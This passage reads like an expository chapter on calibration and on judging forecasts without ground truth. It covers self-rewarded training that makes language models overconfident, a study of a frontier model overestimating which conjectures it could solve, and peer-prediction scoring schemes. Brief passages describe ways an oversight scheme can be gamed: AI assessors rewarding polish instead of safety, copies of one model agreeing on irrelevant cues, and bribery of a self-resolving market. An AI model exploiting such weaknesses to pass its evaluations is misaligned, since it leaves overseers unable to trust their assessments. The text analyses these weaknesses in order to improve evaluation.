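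In the multiple-choice test, the experimenters chose the answers, and the extra confidence went to right and wrong ones alike. Some extra confidence could be reasonable in ordinary use, because a model usually produces an answer to which it assigned a high probability. To reduce the bias, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is. This improves calibration without retraining, but models remain overconfident. Even with answers in the user's turn, average confidence in the four options of a single question added up to between 135% and 243%, depending on how the researchers asked. A developer who asks a model to review its own earlier verdict on another system should expect the same bias.

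### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Human preferences at least bring in information from outside the model. Some newer methods take the reward from the model's own output, so developers can train on questions that nobody has answered. One method samples several answers to a question and rewards those that match the majority. Another rewards low entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities for the next token are, and it is zero when one token has all the probability. A third rewards "self-certainty", which measures how far those probabilities are from being equal. None of these rewards depends on whether the answer is right. Majority voting uses the model's expectation in place of the outcome, much as people do according to the constructivist coding hypothesis.

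Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers. On every question it gives its favourite answer in 60% of samples, and the favourite is right on 60 of the 100 questions. The model is calibrated. Now its developers reward every sample that matches the majority. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how far one full round of this training would move the favourite's share $s$:

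$$s_{\text{new}} = \frac{s\,e^{1/\beta}}{s\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - s}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near its previous version. With $\beta = 1$, each round multiplies the odds on the favourite by about 2.7.

| Round | Favourite's share of samples | Questions where the favourite is right | Single samples that are right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 52% | 0.24 |
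| 1 | 80% | 60% | 56% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 92% | 60% | 58% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 97% | 60% | 59% | 0.38 |
| Limit | 100% | 60% | 60% | 0.40 |

He et al. prove that the majority answer's share converges to 100% as long as the majority answer stays the same and every update raises its share. Real updates are smaller than the formula's full rounds, so convergence takes longer, but the limit is the same.

Single samples become more accurate even though the model learns nothing about which answers are right. At the start, a sample is right if it gives a correct favourite (0.6 × 0.6) or avoids a wrong one (0.4 × 0.4), which happens 52% of the time. By the end the model always gives its favourite, so 60% of samples are right, and a benchmark that grades one answer per question would show an 8-point gain. But the Brier score becomes much worse than the 0.25 the model would get by assigning 50% to every answer.

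A real training run shows much the same pattern. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twice on the same maths problems, once rewarding the majority answer and once the correct one. With majority rewards, the gap between the share of samples that matched the majority and the share that were right grew from 9 to 15 percentage points. With correct-answer rewards, it stayed at 9 to 10. The comparison ties this calibration drift to the missing ground truth, at least over a short run. On a test set of 500 competition problems, majority rewards raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points but the accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote by only 2.6. Most of the single-answer gain therefore came from the model giving its majority answer more often.

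The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats each question separately. A model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one can improve answers to another. Among the hardest test problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After training, the majority answer was right for 13 of these, about three times as many as chance would explain. Wilson and colleagues argue that right votes push the parameters in a shared direction, while wrong votes push them in unrelated directions and largely cancel out.

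They tested this by corrupting correct labels. Flipping up to 30% of them at random left the average direction of the update unchanged. Flipping 20% by a single rule based on response length reduced the cosine between the corrupted and correct updates to 0.29, where 1 means identical directions. Majority rewards should therefore be most harmful where a model makes the same kind of mistake on many questions, such as when a model that judges other systems consistently trusts fluent explanations.

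### Early gains and later decline

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewarded low entropy in six instruction-tuned models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. Accuracy rose on all five of their benchmarks, though sometimes only slightly. Because models can lose marks for putting answers in the wrong format, the researchers also trained versions with a reward for correct formatting alone. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

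| Benchmark | Before training | Format reward only | Low-entropy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 90.6% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| AMC (school mathematics contest) | 42.3% | 45.8% | 51.8% |
| AIME (harder contest) | 11.0% | 15.6% | 27.0% |
| GPQA (doctoral-level science) | 31.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% |

The gain on AIME is large, but that test has only 30 problems, and even rewarding answers at random raised the score to 15.6%. Except on GSM8K, the researchers trained and tested each model on the same problems, but did not show it the answers. On GSM8K, the format reward alone did better than the low-entropy reward for three of the six models.

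Prabhudesai and colleagues also found that confidence and accuracy rose together during training, and concluded that the model was well calibrated overall. That doesn't follow, because confidence and single-sample accuracy can rise together while the gap between them widens, as in the 60% example. The researchers report no calibration score after training.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, found that similar rewards helped at first and then did harm. They trained several Qwen models on 7,500 maths problems and tested them on separate ones. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy on MATH500 changed as follows:

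| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

Much of the early gain came from better formatting. In a breakdown of about 500 responses from Qwen2.5-3B, the number with both the right answer and the right format rose from 260 to 288 in the first 20 steps. But the number with the right answer in any format went from 291 to 289, then fell to 261 by step 40. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence, because entropy fell and words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of mind, became rarer. They did not measure calibration directly, but the fall in both entropy and accuracy suggests a widening gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

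Better formatting and sharper sampling can both produce quick gains, and a short run may stop before performance declines. He et al. trained a small Qwen3 model on about 17,000 problems with five kinds of self-generated reward, and performance eventually fell with all five. Even the most stable settings lasted only about 1,000 steps. Some of the failures had little to do with reasoning. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, and rewarding low entropy led to repetitive text. Small training sets were safer, which may have helped Prabhudesai's models on the smaller benchmarks. When He et al. trained on 25 problems one at a time, the model became more confident in its original answer on 22 of them, whether that answer was right or wrong.

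The model's starting knowledge matters too. In Zhang's experiment, the maths-specialised model was still improving at step 80, but that may have been too early to see a decline. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that a specialised Qwen model of the same size stayed stable with majority rewards but collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded for self-certainty.

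These differences do not fully explain why the two papers disagree. Zhang and colleagues also tried the low-entropy reward that Prabhudesai and colleagues used, and their instruction-tuned model still got worse from the first checkpoint. Prabhudesai and colleagues report improvements in instruction-tuned models of other sizes. The reward therefore can't explain the disagreement. The two teams also used different models and training sets, and it is hard to say which difference was responsible.

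### When self-feedback improved calibration

The strongest contrary evidence comes from the self-feedback method that van Niekerk and colleagues developed. They had a frozen copy of a model write ten answers to each question, and ranked them by the average gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens at each position in the final answer. A reward model learned these rankings, and the language model then trained against it. The table compares calibration error before and after:

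| Model and test | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, common-sense questions | 54.5% → 61.1% | 25.1 → 19.6 points |
| Gemma 2, school science | 97.0% → 97.0% | 16.1 → 5.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5, easier arithmetic | 79.4% → 78.1% | 20.8 → 18.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5, harder arithmetic | 53.7% → 58.6% | 42.9 → 41.9 points |
| Gemma 2, easier arithmetic | 98.1% → 98.8% | 7.4 → 7.8 points |
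| Gemma 2, harder arithmetic | 85.6% → 88.1% | 12.2 → 12.5 points |

Calibration improved in four of the six comparisons. When the researchers trained directly on the rankings, without a reward model, calibration got worse in five of six.

The largest improvement is compatible with the 60% example. Gemma 2 was right on 97% of the science questions, so overconfidence can account for at most 3 of its 16 points of calibration error. The rest must have been underconfidence, which a reward for confidence would probably reduce. Phi-2's accuracy rose by 6.7 points and its calibration error fell by 5.5, so the model may have become more accurate without becoming less confident.

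The method also avoids the loop in the example because it uses one set of rankings from a frozen model, so growing confidence doesn't feed back into the next reward. Van Niekerk and colleagues warn that the method may reinforce confident factual errors, and that repeated rounds, which they have not tested, could make a model drift.

### One hundred conjectures

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested a model's stated confidence on questions that had no known answer when it made its forecasts. In August 2026, the researchers asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions. They asked for half to be little known and half moderately well known. The model gave each conjecture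 a probability of success between 50% and 99%, then worked on all of them until 1 September, using literature searches, computation and parallel copies of itself.

The researchers excluded 13 conjectures from the main analysis. Eight had solutions before the forecasts, including two that the model had found while making the list. Three had no clear true-or-false statement. Two left out conditions from the original problems, and the model's answers relied on those omissions. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, with proofs checked in the Lean proof language.

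| Stated probability | Conjectures | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The model's average stated probability was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it produced only nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by saying 50% every time. Its probabilities still distinguished solved from unsolved problems to some extent, since a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. That figure rests on few independent successes, because five of the nine solutions came from two groups of closely related problems.

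The model often reduced a conjecture to a simpler claim and treated the reduction as nearly a proof. It gave 90% confidence to one problem about minimal surfaces, but its approach led to inequalities it could not prove.

The model's overconfidence probably looked worse because of how it chose the problems. Anyone who searches a large field for problems that seem easy will tend to pick ones whose difficulty they have underestimated. A well-calibrated forecaster would allow for this, but the result doesn't show how the model would do on problems someone else had chosen. Khaitan and colleagues also don't specify the exact prompts or how much effort the model spent on each problem, and more effort might have produced more solutions. The study also doesn't show which stage of training caused the overconfidence.

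## Scoring a report against other reports

When nobody can look up the answer, we can still compare one judgment with another. Peer prediction scores a report by how well it predicts, or helps to predict, reports from other people or models. As with the panel's verdict earlier, people may report what they expect their peers to say instead of what they believe. Peer-prediction methods try to design the scoring rule so that honest reports score highest.

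### Turning a report into a prediction

The method takes its name from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005), whose example shows why a simple reward for agreement fails. Half of all products are good. A buyer has an 85% chance of a good experience with a good product and a 45% chance with a bad one. After a bad experience, a buyer should lower the probability that the product is good from 50% to 21%, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience (0.21 × 0.85 + 0.79 × 0.45). A disappointed buyer who is paid for agreeing with the next buyer will therefore report a good experience.

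Miller and colleagues use the report to make a prediction instead. When a buyer reports a bad experience, the organisers calculate that another buyer has a 54% chance of reporting a good one. When a buyer reports a good experience, they calculate 71%. They then look at another buyer's actual report and score the prediction with a strictly proper rule. With the logarithmic score, where lower is better, a buyer who expects the other buyer to be honest faces these average penalties:

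| Buyer's experience | Penalty for reporting "good" | Penalty for reporting "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Bad | 0.76 | 0.69 |

Honesty gives the lower penalty in both rows because the rule is strictly proper. A disappointed buyer's own estimate is 54%, and the organisers will use that figure only if the buyer reports the bad experience. Honest reporting by everyone is therefore an equilibrium, meaning nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. The same argument works for any number of possible experiences, as long as each leads to a different prediction about the other buyer.

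Multiplying all the payments by a positive constant doesn't change which report is best. The organisers can therefore scale up the payments until examining the product carefully is worth a buyer's time.

The method requires everyone to start from the same probabilities (here 50%, 85% and 45%), known as a common prior, and the organisers must know them. It can fail when someone has extra information about the peer. Miller and colleagues compare this to an employee who has some idea of the boss's opinion and shifts their own towards it. Similarly, an assessor of AI models who knows that the other assessor is lenient has a reason to give a more lenient report. The organisers can reduce the problem by choosing the peer at random after the reports are in, or by asking separately for any information that would help predict the peer's report.

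### The Bayesian Truth Serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec published the Bayesian Truth Serum, which still assumes a common prior but doesn't require the organisers to know it. Each respondent picks an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will pick each answer. A respondent who picks answer $k$ receives

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} \;+\; \alpha\sum_j \bar{x}_j\,\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}.$$

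Here $\bar{x}_j$ is the share of respondents who picked answer $j$, $y_j$ is the share predicted by the respondent being scored, $\bar{y}_j$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. A higher score is better. The logarithm on the left scores the respondent's answer, and is positive when that answer is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than respondents predicted. The sum on the right scores the respondent's predictions, and reaches its maximum of zero when they match the actual shares.

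With a very large number of buyers, the product example gives these answer scores:

| Product | Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | "Good" | 85% | 68% | +0.22 |
| Good | "Bad" | 15% | 31% | −0.73 |
| Bad | "Good" | 45% | 61% | −0.30 |
| Bad | "Bad" | 55% | 37% | +0.38 |

A buyer with a bad experience thinks the product has a 21% chance of being good. They expect a score of +0.15 for answering "bad" and −0.19 for answering "good", even though they expect most people to answer "good". A buyer with a good experience expects +0.04 for honestly answering "good" and −0.34 for answering "bad".

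This works because people's own experiences affect how they expect others to answer. Disappointed buyers predict that 46% of answers will be "bad", while satisfied buyers predict 29%. The average prediction lies between the two, so disappointed buyers expect "bad" to be more common than the average prediction. In general, people expect their own opinion to be surprisingly common.

A more exact explanation connects the answer score to the truth. Let $t$ be the true state, in this case whether the product is good or bad. If a very large number of respondents are honest, and their experiences are independent once $t$ is fixed, Bayes' rule turns the answer score into

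$$\sum_j \Pr(j\mid t)\,\ln\frac{\Pr(t\mid k,j)}{\Pr(t\mid j)}.$$

This measures how much answer $k$ would raise the probability that another respondent, who holds opinion $j$, gives to the truth $t$. It is a logarithmic score on $t$, although nobody ever observes $t$. Since the logarithmic score is strictly proper, respondents do best by answering honestly, which leads others to the probability that the respondents themselves would hold if they knew both opinions.

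The method needs many respondents, because the proof assumes that one person's answer does not noticeably change the averages. Later versions work with small groups. The extra question also makes the method harder to explain. Lehmann (2024), a review of such mechanisms, suggests that simple and intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

*Surprising Popularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, notes that the method can be applied to almost any topic, including the morality of abortion, because the organisers never need to learn the truth. On a moral question, however, $t$ is whatever makes people's opinions correlate, which might be a moral truth or a shared upbringing.

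### Correcting for a reference that is sometimes wrong

An honest respondent can still be badly overconfident, so rewarding honesty is not enough to measure calibration. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) points out that ordinary peer-prediction scores measure how a report correlates with other reports, not how good it is. Surrogate scoring rules are meant to recover the score a forecast would have received against the truth.

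Suppose the organisers have a reference answer $z$ that rejects 20% of true claims and accepts 10% of false ones. If they score forecasts directly against $z$, someone who is 90% confident in a claim should report 73%, the chance that $z$ accepts it (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Liu, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, correct for this. Let $e_1$ be the chance that the reference is wrong when the claim is true, and $e_0$ the chance that it is wrong when the claim is false. Let $S(q,y)$ be any strictly proper score for a forecast $q$ and outcome $y$. The organisers use $\varphi(q,z)$ in its place:

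$$\text{(1)}\quad \varphi(q,1)=\frac{(1-e_0)\,S(q,1)-e_1\,S(q,0)}{1-e_1-e_0}$$

$$\text{(2)}\quad \varphi(q,0)=\frac{(1-e_1)\,S(q,0)-e_0\,S(q,1)}{1-e_1-e_0}$$

To check the correction, average $\varphi$ over the reference's errors, first for a true claim and then for a false one:

$$\text{(3)}\quad (1-e_1)\,\varphi(q,1)+e_1\,\varphi(q,0)=\frac{(1-e_1)(1-e_0)-e_1e_0}{1-e_1-e_0}\,S(q,1)=S(q,1)$$

$$\text{(4)}\quad e_0\,\varphi(q,1)+(1-e_0)\,\varphi(q,0)=\frac{(1-e_0)(1-e_1)-e_0e_1}{1-e_1-e_0}\,S(q,0)=S(q,0)$$

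The unwanted terms cancel in both lines, leaving the true score. For example, a forecast of 80% has a Brier score of 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. With the error rates above, its surrogate score is −0.13 when the reference accepts the claim and 0.73 when the reference rejects it. If the claim is true, the surrogate score averages 0.8 × (−0.13) + 0.2 × 0.73, or 0.04.

A single surrogate score can be very misleading, and can even be an impossible Brier score, such as −0.13. The problem gets worse as the reference gets less reliable, because the denominator shrinks. If both error rates were 40%, the same forecast would score either −1.16 or 1.84. The average would still be right, but the organisers would need many more questions to estimate it.

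They also need to know the error rates. Liu and colleagues estimate them from how often forecasters agree. For each question, they pick a random peer and convert the peer's probability into a yes or no by chance, so a forecast of 70% becomes "yes" 70% of the time. This gives the reference answer. Let $p$ be the share of claims that are true. Across many questions, the shares on which one, two and three randomly chosen peers all say "yes" are

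$$\text{(5)}\quad a = p(1-e_1)+(1-p)e_0$$

$$\text{(6)}\quad b = p(1-e_1)^2+(1-p)e_0^2$$

$$\text{(7)}\quad c = p(1-e_1)^3+(1-p)e_0^3$$

The organisers can observe $a$, $b$ and $c$ without knowing any answers, and then solve for the three unknowns. For example, if the shares are 31%, 19.9% and 15.43%, one solution is that 30% of the claims are true and the error rates are 20% and 10%. The equations also have a mirror-image solution, in which 70% of the claims are true and the peers are usually wrong. Assuming that the reference is better than chance ($e_1+e_0<1$) rules out the mirror image. Knowing whether more than half of the claims are true also rules it out, and Liu and colleagues use this condition. Their version also works if everyone reverses their answers.

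With enough questions and forecasters, honest reporting is then a forecaster's best strategy whatever the others do, as long as the others' reports carry some information and each forecaster uses the same strategy on every question. This is stronger than the result for buyers, where honesty was best only if the other buyer was honest too. The method requires at least three reports on each question, and the questions must be similar enough that the error rates stay the same across them. If assessors make more mistakes on the most capable AI models, error rates estimated from all models will give the wrong correction for the most capable ones.

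Assessors' errors must also be independent given the truth, which is hard to defend when they have similar training. Suppose 60% of AI models give polished explanations, and assessors judge safety only by that polish. They call 90% of these models safe and 10% of the others, but 70% of these models and 30% of the others are actually safe. Equations 5 to 7 would give error rates of 10%, because polish would take the place of the truth in them. The assessors' real error rates are 28% for safe models and 41% for unsafe ones. A forecaster who predicted polish would get a better surrogate score than one who predicted safety.

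Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 datasets of questions with known answers. Four came from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, and three from the later Hybrid Forecasting Competition. The other seven came from MIT and covered subjects such as state capitals and the prices of artworks. The researchers calculated each forecaster's surrogate score from the forecasts alone, then compared it with the score based on the answers.

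The correlation between surrogate and true scores was above 0.8 on nine of the 14 datasets for each of three scoring rules. The surrogate scores were about 20% too low, which made forecasters look better than they were. The method was less successful at finding the best forecasters, as only about 40% of the top 10% by surrogate score were in the true top 10% by Brier score. When the researchers reduced the data to four or five forecasts per question, correlations fell. A simpler method, which scores people against an exaggerated version of the average forecast, then reached correlations above 0.8 on more datasets than surrogate scoring did under the Brier and logarithmic scores.

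These results show that forecasts alone can contain enough information to identify good forecasters, but the conditions were favourable. The majority was right on 86% to 96% of questions in the seven tournament datasets, but on only 58% to 76% in the MIT datasets. The forecasts also came from existing projects, so the test provides little evidence of how people would behave if their pay depended on surrogate scores.

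### Markets that pay out on a later forecast

A prediction market normally pays traders once the outcome is known. Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market that pays them based on the final forecast instead. Traders arrive one at a time, see the earlier forecasts, and give their own. The last trader knows what the earlier forecasts revealed and also has some private information, so the market can use the last forecast in place of the outcome.

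If a trader moves the forecast from $q_{\text{old}}$ to $q_{\text{new}}$ and the final forecast is $r$, the trader receives

$$r\ln\frac{q_{\text{new}}}{q_{\text{old}}}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q_{\text{new}}}{1-q_{\text{old}}}.$$

This is the reduction in cross-entropy, the average logarithmic penalty a forecast would receive if the event happened with probability $r$. A trader who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 80% and loses 0.17 if it is 40%.

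The best report under this formula is the trader's expectation of $r$. If everyone is honest and rational, that expectation equals the trader's own probability, because nobody can predict which way new evidence will move a well-informed forecast (a version of the martingale property). But the trader's report also affects $r$, which complicates this argument.

Buyers of the product from the earlier example can show how this goes wrong. The market opens at 50%, and the first trader has had a good experience, so the honest forecast that the product is good is 65%. A trader who pretended to have had a bad experience would report 21%. Later traders would believe this and combine it with their own experiences. The trader's expected payment depends on how many later traders there are:

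| Later traders | Payment for the honest 65% | Payment for the false 21% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.112 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.048 | −0.011 |
| Very many | 0.048 | −0.398 |

With only one later trader, a trader earns more than twice as much by lying as by being honest. A bad experience is stronger evidence than a good one, so a false report of a bad experience pulls the next forecast close to that report. The formula also pays more for agreement on a confident forecast than on an uncertain one. As more traders add their own evidence, the lie has less effect on the final forecast.

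Hiding the report from the later trader creates a different problem. A forecaster who believes the probability is 65% would expect a single trader with separate evidence to report only 53% on average, so would move their own forecast towards 50%, everyone's starting point. This incentive also disappears when the later trader has enough additional evidence.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that each trader does best by being honest, provided the others are honest, when enough traders come between that trader and the final forecast. Their general formula is conservative because it has to cover every trader at every market price. In the product example it requires 31 later traders, although three are enough to make the first trader's lie unprofitable. The market needs more traders when each trader's evidence is less informative.

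If traders know who will go last, that trader has no later forecast to match and so no financial reason to be careful. The trader before them is then scored against an unreliable forecast, and the problem can spread back to the first trader. Miller and colleagues describe the same problem when buyers report in a known order.

Random stopping prevents this. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last $k$ traders receive a flat fee, and everyone else is paid by the formula. If the closing probability is 1% and $k$ is 31, the market will attract 100 traders on average, and each trader will arrive with a 73% chance of being paid by the formula. With a known closing time, the last 31 would know that their forecasts could not affect their pay.

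### Manipulation and side deals

The proof covers traders who take part once, act alone and care only about their payment from the market. An ordinary prediction market eventually corrects a manipulated price, because the outcome arrives and the manipulators lose money. In a self-resolving market, the final forecast determines the payments, so anyone who controls that forecast can pay themselves.

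Suppose a trader has moved the forecast from 50% to 80%. The trader earns 0.19 if the final forecast is 80%, and 0.46 if it is 99%. The last trader gets the same fee either way, so a small bribe might be enough to make them report 99%. Random stopping makes this more expensive, because nobody knows in advance who the last trader will be. The manipulator would have to bribe many traders or keep returning under different names.

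Outside interests create a similar motive. A company might lose a little money in the market to make its new AI model look safe, and gain far more when a regulator approves the model. Miller and colleagues suggest raising the payments until honesty is worth more than the outside interest. This requires the organisers to know roughly how large that interest is, and also increases what a group of colluding traders can win. Miller and colleagues also suggest choosing the reference person late and at random, looking for suspicious patterns in the reports, and having an outside expert evaluate suspicious cases.

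Traders can also distort the forecast without meaning to. If two traders hear about the same bad experience and each treats it as private evidence, the market will count it twice. In the product example, the forecast falls to 7%, although the evidence supports 21%. Language models trained on much the same text could easily make this mistake.

The common prior is an even stronger assumption when the aim is to check calibration. It means traders agree on how much each piece of evidence should change their minds. If they all overestimate how much a passed safety test shows, the final forecast will be overconfident even if everyone reports honestly, and the market will reward the traders who moved it there.

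### When everyone gives the same answer

Honesty is rarely the only equilibrium. In Miller and colleagues' example, every buyer could report a good experience, whatever happened. Each report would then produce a 71% prediction that the peer will say "good", and the peer always would. The average penalty would be 0.34, compared with 0.63 when everyone is honest. A buyer who alone reported a bad experience would raise their own penalty to 0.62. Always saying "good" is therefore an equilibrium, but an uninformative one, because the reports no longer depend on the product.

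*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) lists such equilibria as one of two main obstacles to using peer prediction in practice, along with the organisers' need to know the prior. Liu and Chen cite an experiment in which groups reached dishonest equilibria more often than the honest one.

Organisers can try to reward honest reporting more than the alternatives. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) does this by choosing the scoring rule carefully and slightly changing the original peer prediction method. For questions with two possible signals, the equilibrium in which everyone reports honestly then has a higher reward than any other.

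Another method, proposed by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh in 2013, rewards two people for agreeing on the same question and subtracts the rate at which their answers to different questions match. In the product example, honest buyers agree about the same product 62.5% of the time and their reports on different products match 54.5% of the time, so they earn 0.08 on average. If everyone always says "good", both rates are 100% and the payment is zero.

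Surrogate scoring and self-resolving markets also pay nothing for a uniform answer. In surrogate scoring, if every peer always says "yes", then $e_1$ is 0 and $e_0$ is 1, so the denominator in equations 1 and 2 is zero and the organisers withhold payment. In a self-resolving market, a trader who repeats the previous forecast earns zero because they haven't improved it. But if honest work takes effort, the payments have to be large enough to compensate for it, or people may still prefer to do no work and earn nothing.

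Some dishonest equilibria remain after these changes. If everyone swaps "yes" and "no", their reports contain the same information as before, and a method based only on the pattern of agreement will give them the same scores. To detect the swap, the organisers need some outside knowledge, such as whether most of the claims are true.

It is harder to stop people from coordinating on an irrelevant cue. Suppose buyers report "good" for every product whose name starts with a letter from A to M, and "bad" for the rest. If half the names fall in each group, buyers always agree about the same product and agree about different products half the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh's method would pay them 0.50, more than six times what honest buyers earn. Their proof excludes this case by assuming that the truth is the only thing connecting people's information. Liu and colleagues make the same assumption and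 note that no method can guarantee honest forecasts without ground truth if people can use side information to coordinate. AI assessors might not need to agree on a cue. Copies of the same language model could respond to the same irrelevant feature of an answer, and their agreement would look like evidence that they were right.

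## How well peer scoring works in practice

Reciprocal scoring is simple enough to explain to a volunteer in a few minutes. Organisers pay forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another skilled group. If forecasters expect that group to be careful and unbiased, their best guess about its median is also their best guess about the truth. Organisers need to know how to find a skilled group, but they don't need to know anyone's prior or error rates.

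### Ten questions with known answers

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions that would soon resolve, so that they could compare it with ordinary scoring. In early June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes. For each quantity, participants gave the five values that they thought the result had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below.

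The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups and offered five $100 prizes in each. In the Brier group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts came closest to the actual results. In the reciprocal group, they went to the people whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, who had ranked in the top 2% across several forecasting tournaments. In the control group, the researchers chose the winners at random. Seventeen superforecasters also took the survey.

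| Group | People | Median error, 50% forecast only | Median error, all five forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Lower scores are better. Zero is the control group's average error, and one unit is that group's standard deviation. Even the control group's median is below zero, because a few very bad forecasts pull the group's average up.

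On the main measure, which used only the 50% forecasts, reciprocal scoring did about as well as Brier scoring (p = 0.40), and both clearly beat the control group. If we compare averages instead of medians, Brier scoring improved on the control group by 0.18 and reciprocal scoring by 0.12. The standard error in each group was about 0.05, so the study could have missed a modest difference between the two methods.

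On the secondary measure, which used all five forecasts, Brier scoring was slightly better (p = 0.03). But this measure adds up the squared distances between the five numbers and the result, so it rewards narrow ranges. If the temperature turns out to be 75 degrees, a forecaster who gave 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 gets a total of 1,125, while one who was certain of 80 and gave it all five times gets only 125, a better score. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two, which may explain its advantage. Neither measure tests calibration, which would require counting how often the results fell below each stated percentile.

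The experiment also used a panel that favoured reciprocal scoring. The superforecasters on it were competing for prizes that depended on the actual results, and the reciprocal group was told that being accurate was the best way to match the panel. On a question about 2100, the panel would have no such prize as an incentive to be accurate.

### Ranking pandemic policies

In their second study, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring on questions that would never resolve. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters spent two weeks predicting how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year. They then predicted the number for each of 13 policies, assuming the government adopted it immediately. This wording avoids the problem of governments adopting measures only when many people are already dying. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close their forecasts came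 to the other team's medians.

The two teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Karger and colleagues later compared the ranking with published research on similar policies:

| Policy | Deaths prevented in 2020, median forecast | Later research |
|---|---|---|
| Stay-at-home order for three weeks | 27,500 | Weak evidence of benefit in several studies |
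| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 | Probably more effective than closing schools and universities |
| Closing schools | 15,000 | Probably less effective than strict mask rules |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 | Relatively weak evidence of benefit |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 | Similar bans were among the least effective measures in Europe |

The forecasters also expected the stay-at-home order, the mask mandate and free masks together to prevent 48,000 deaths. Their separate estimates for the three policies add up to 64,750. The lower combined estimate makes sense because a mask prevents fewer infections when people stay at home.

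The hindsight check is encouraging but weak evidence. The forecasters' top single policy has the least clear support from later studies, though the researchers note that the order in their question was stricter than most American orders. The studies also covered different places and versions of the policies, and Monrad co-wrote the European study.

The forecasts of total deaths, which did resolve, were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, and the forecasters typically gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths. By 29 September the count was already just under 317,000. A forecaster who had foreseen this would have lost money by reporting it, because the other team did not expect it.

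Nineteen of the participants completed an anonymous survey afterwards. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes had not, and put the average difference between their beliefs and their reports at about 15%. Asked about reasons for misreporting, seven people said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four said they had expected the other team to be biased in a particular direction. So even experienced forecasters sometimes tried to predict the other team's forecasts rather than the number of deaths.

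### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other sources. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages. The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other participants' forecasts.

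For forecasts about years after 2030, the institute used a different form of reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Their reciprocal scores depended only on their predictions of others' forecasts. This removes the incentive to shift one's own forecast towards the group's, but the score also doesn't directly reward careful work on that forecast.

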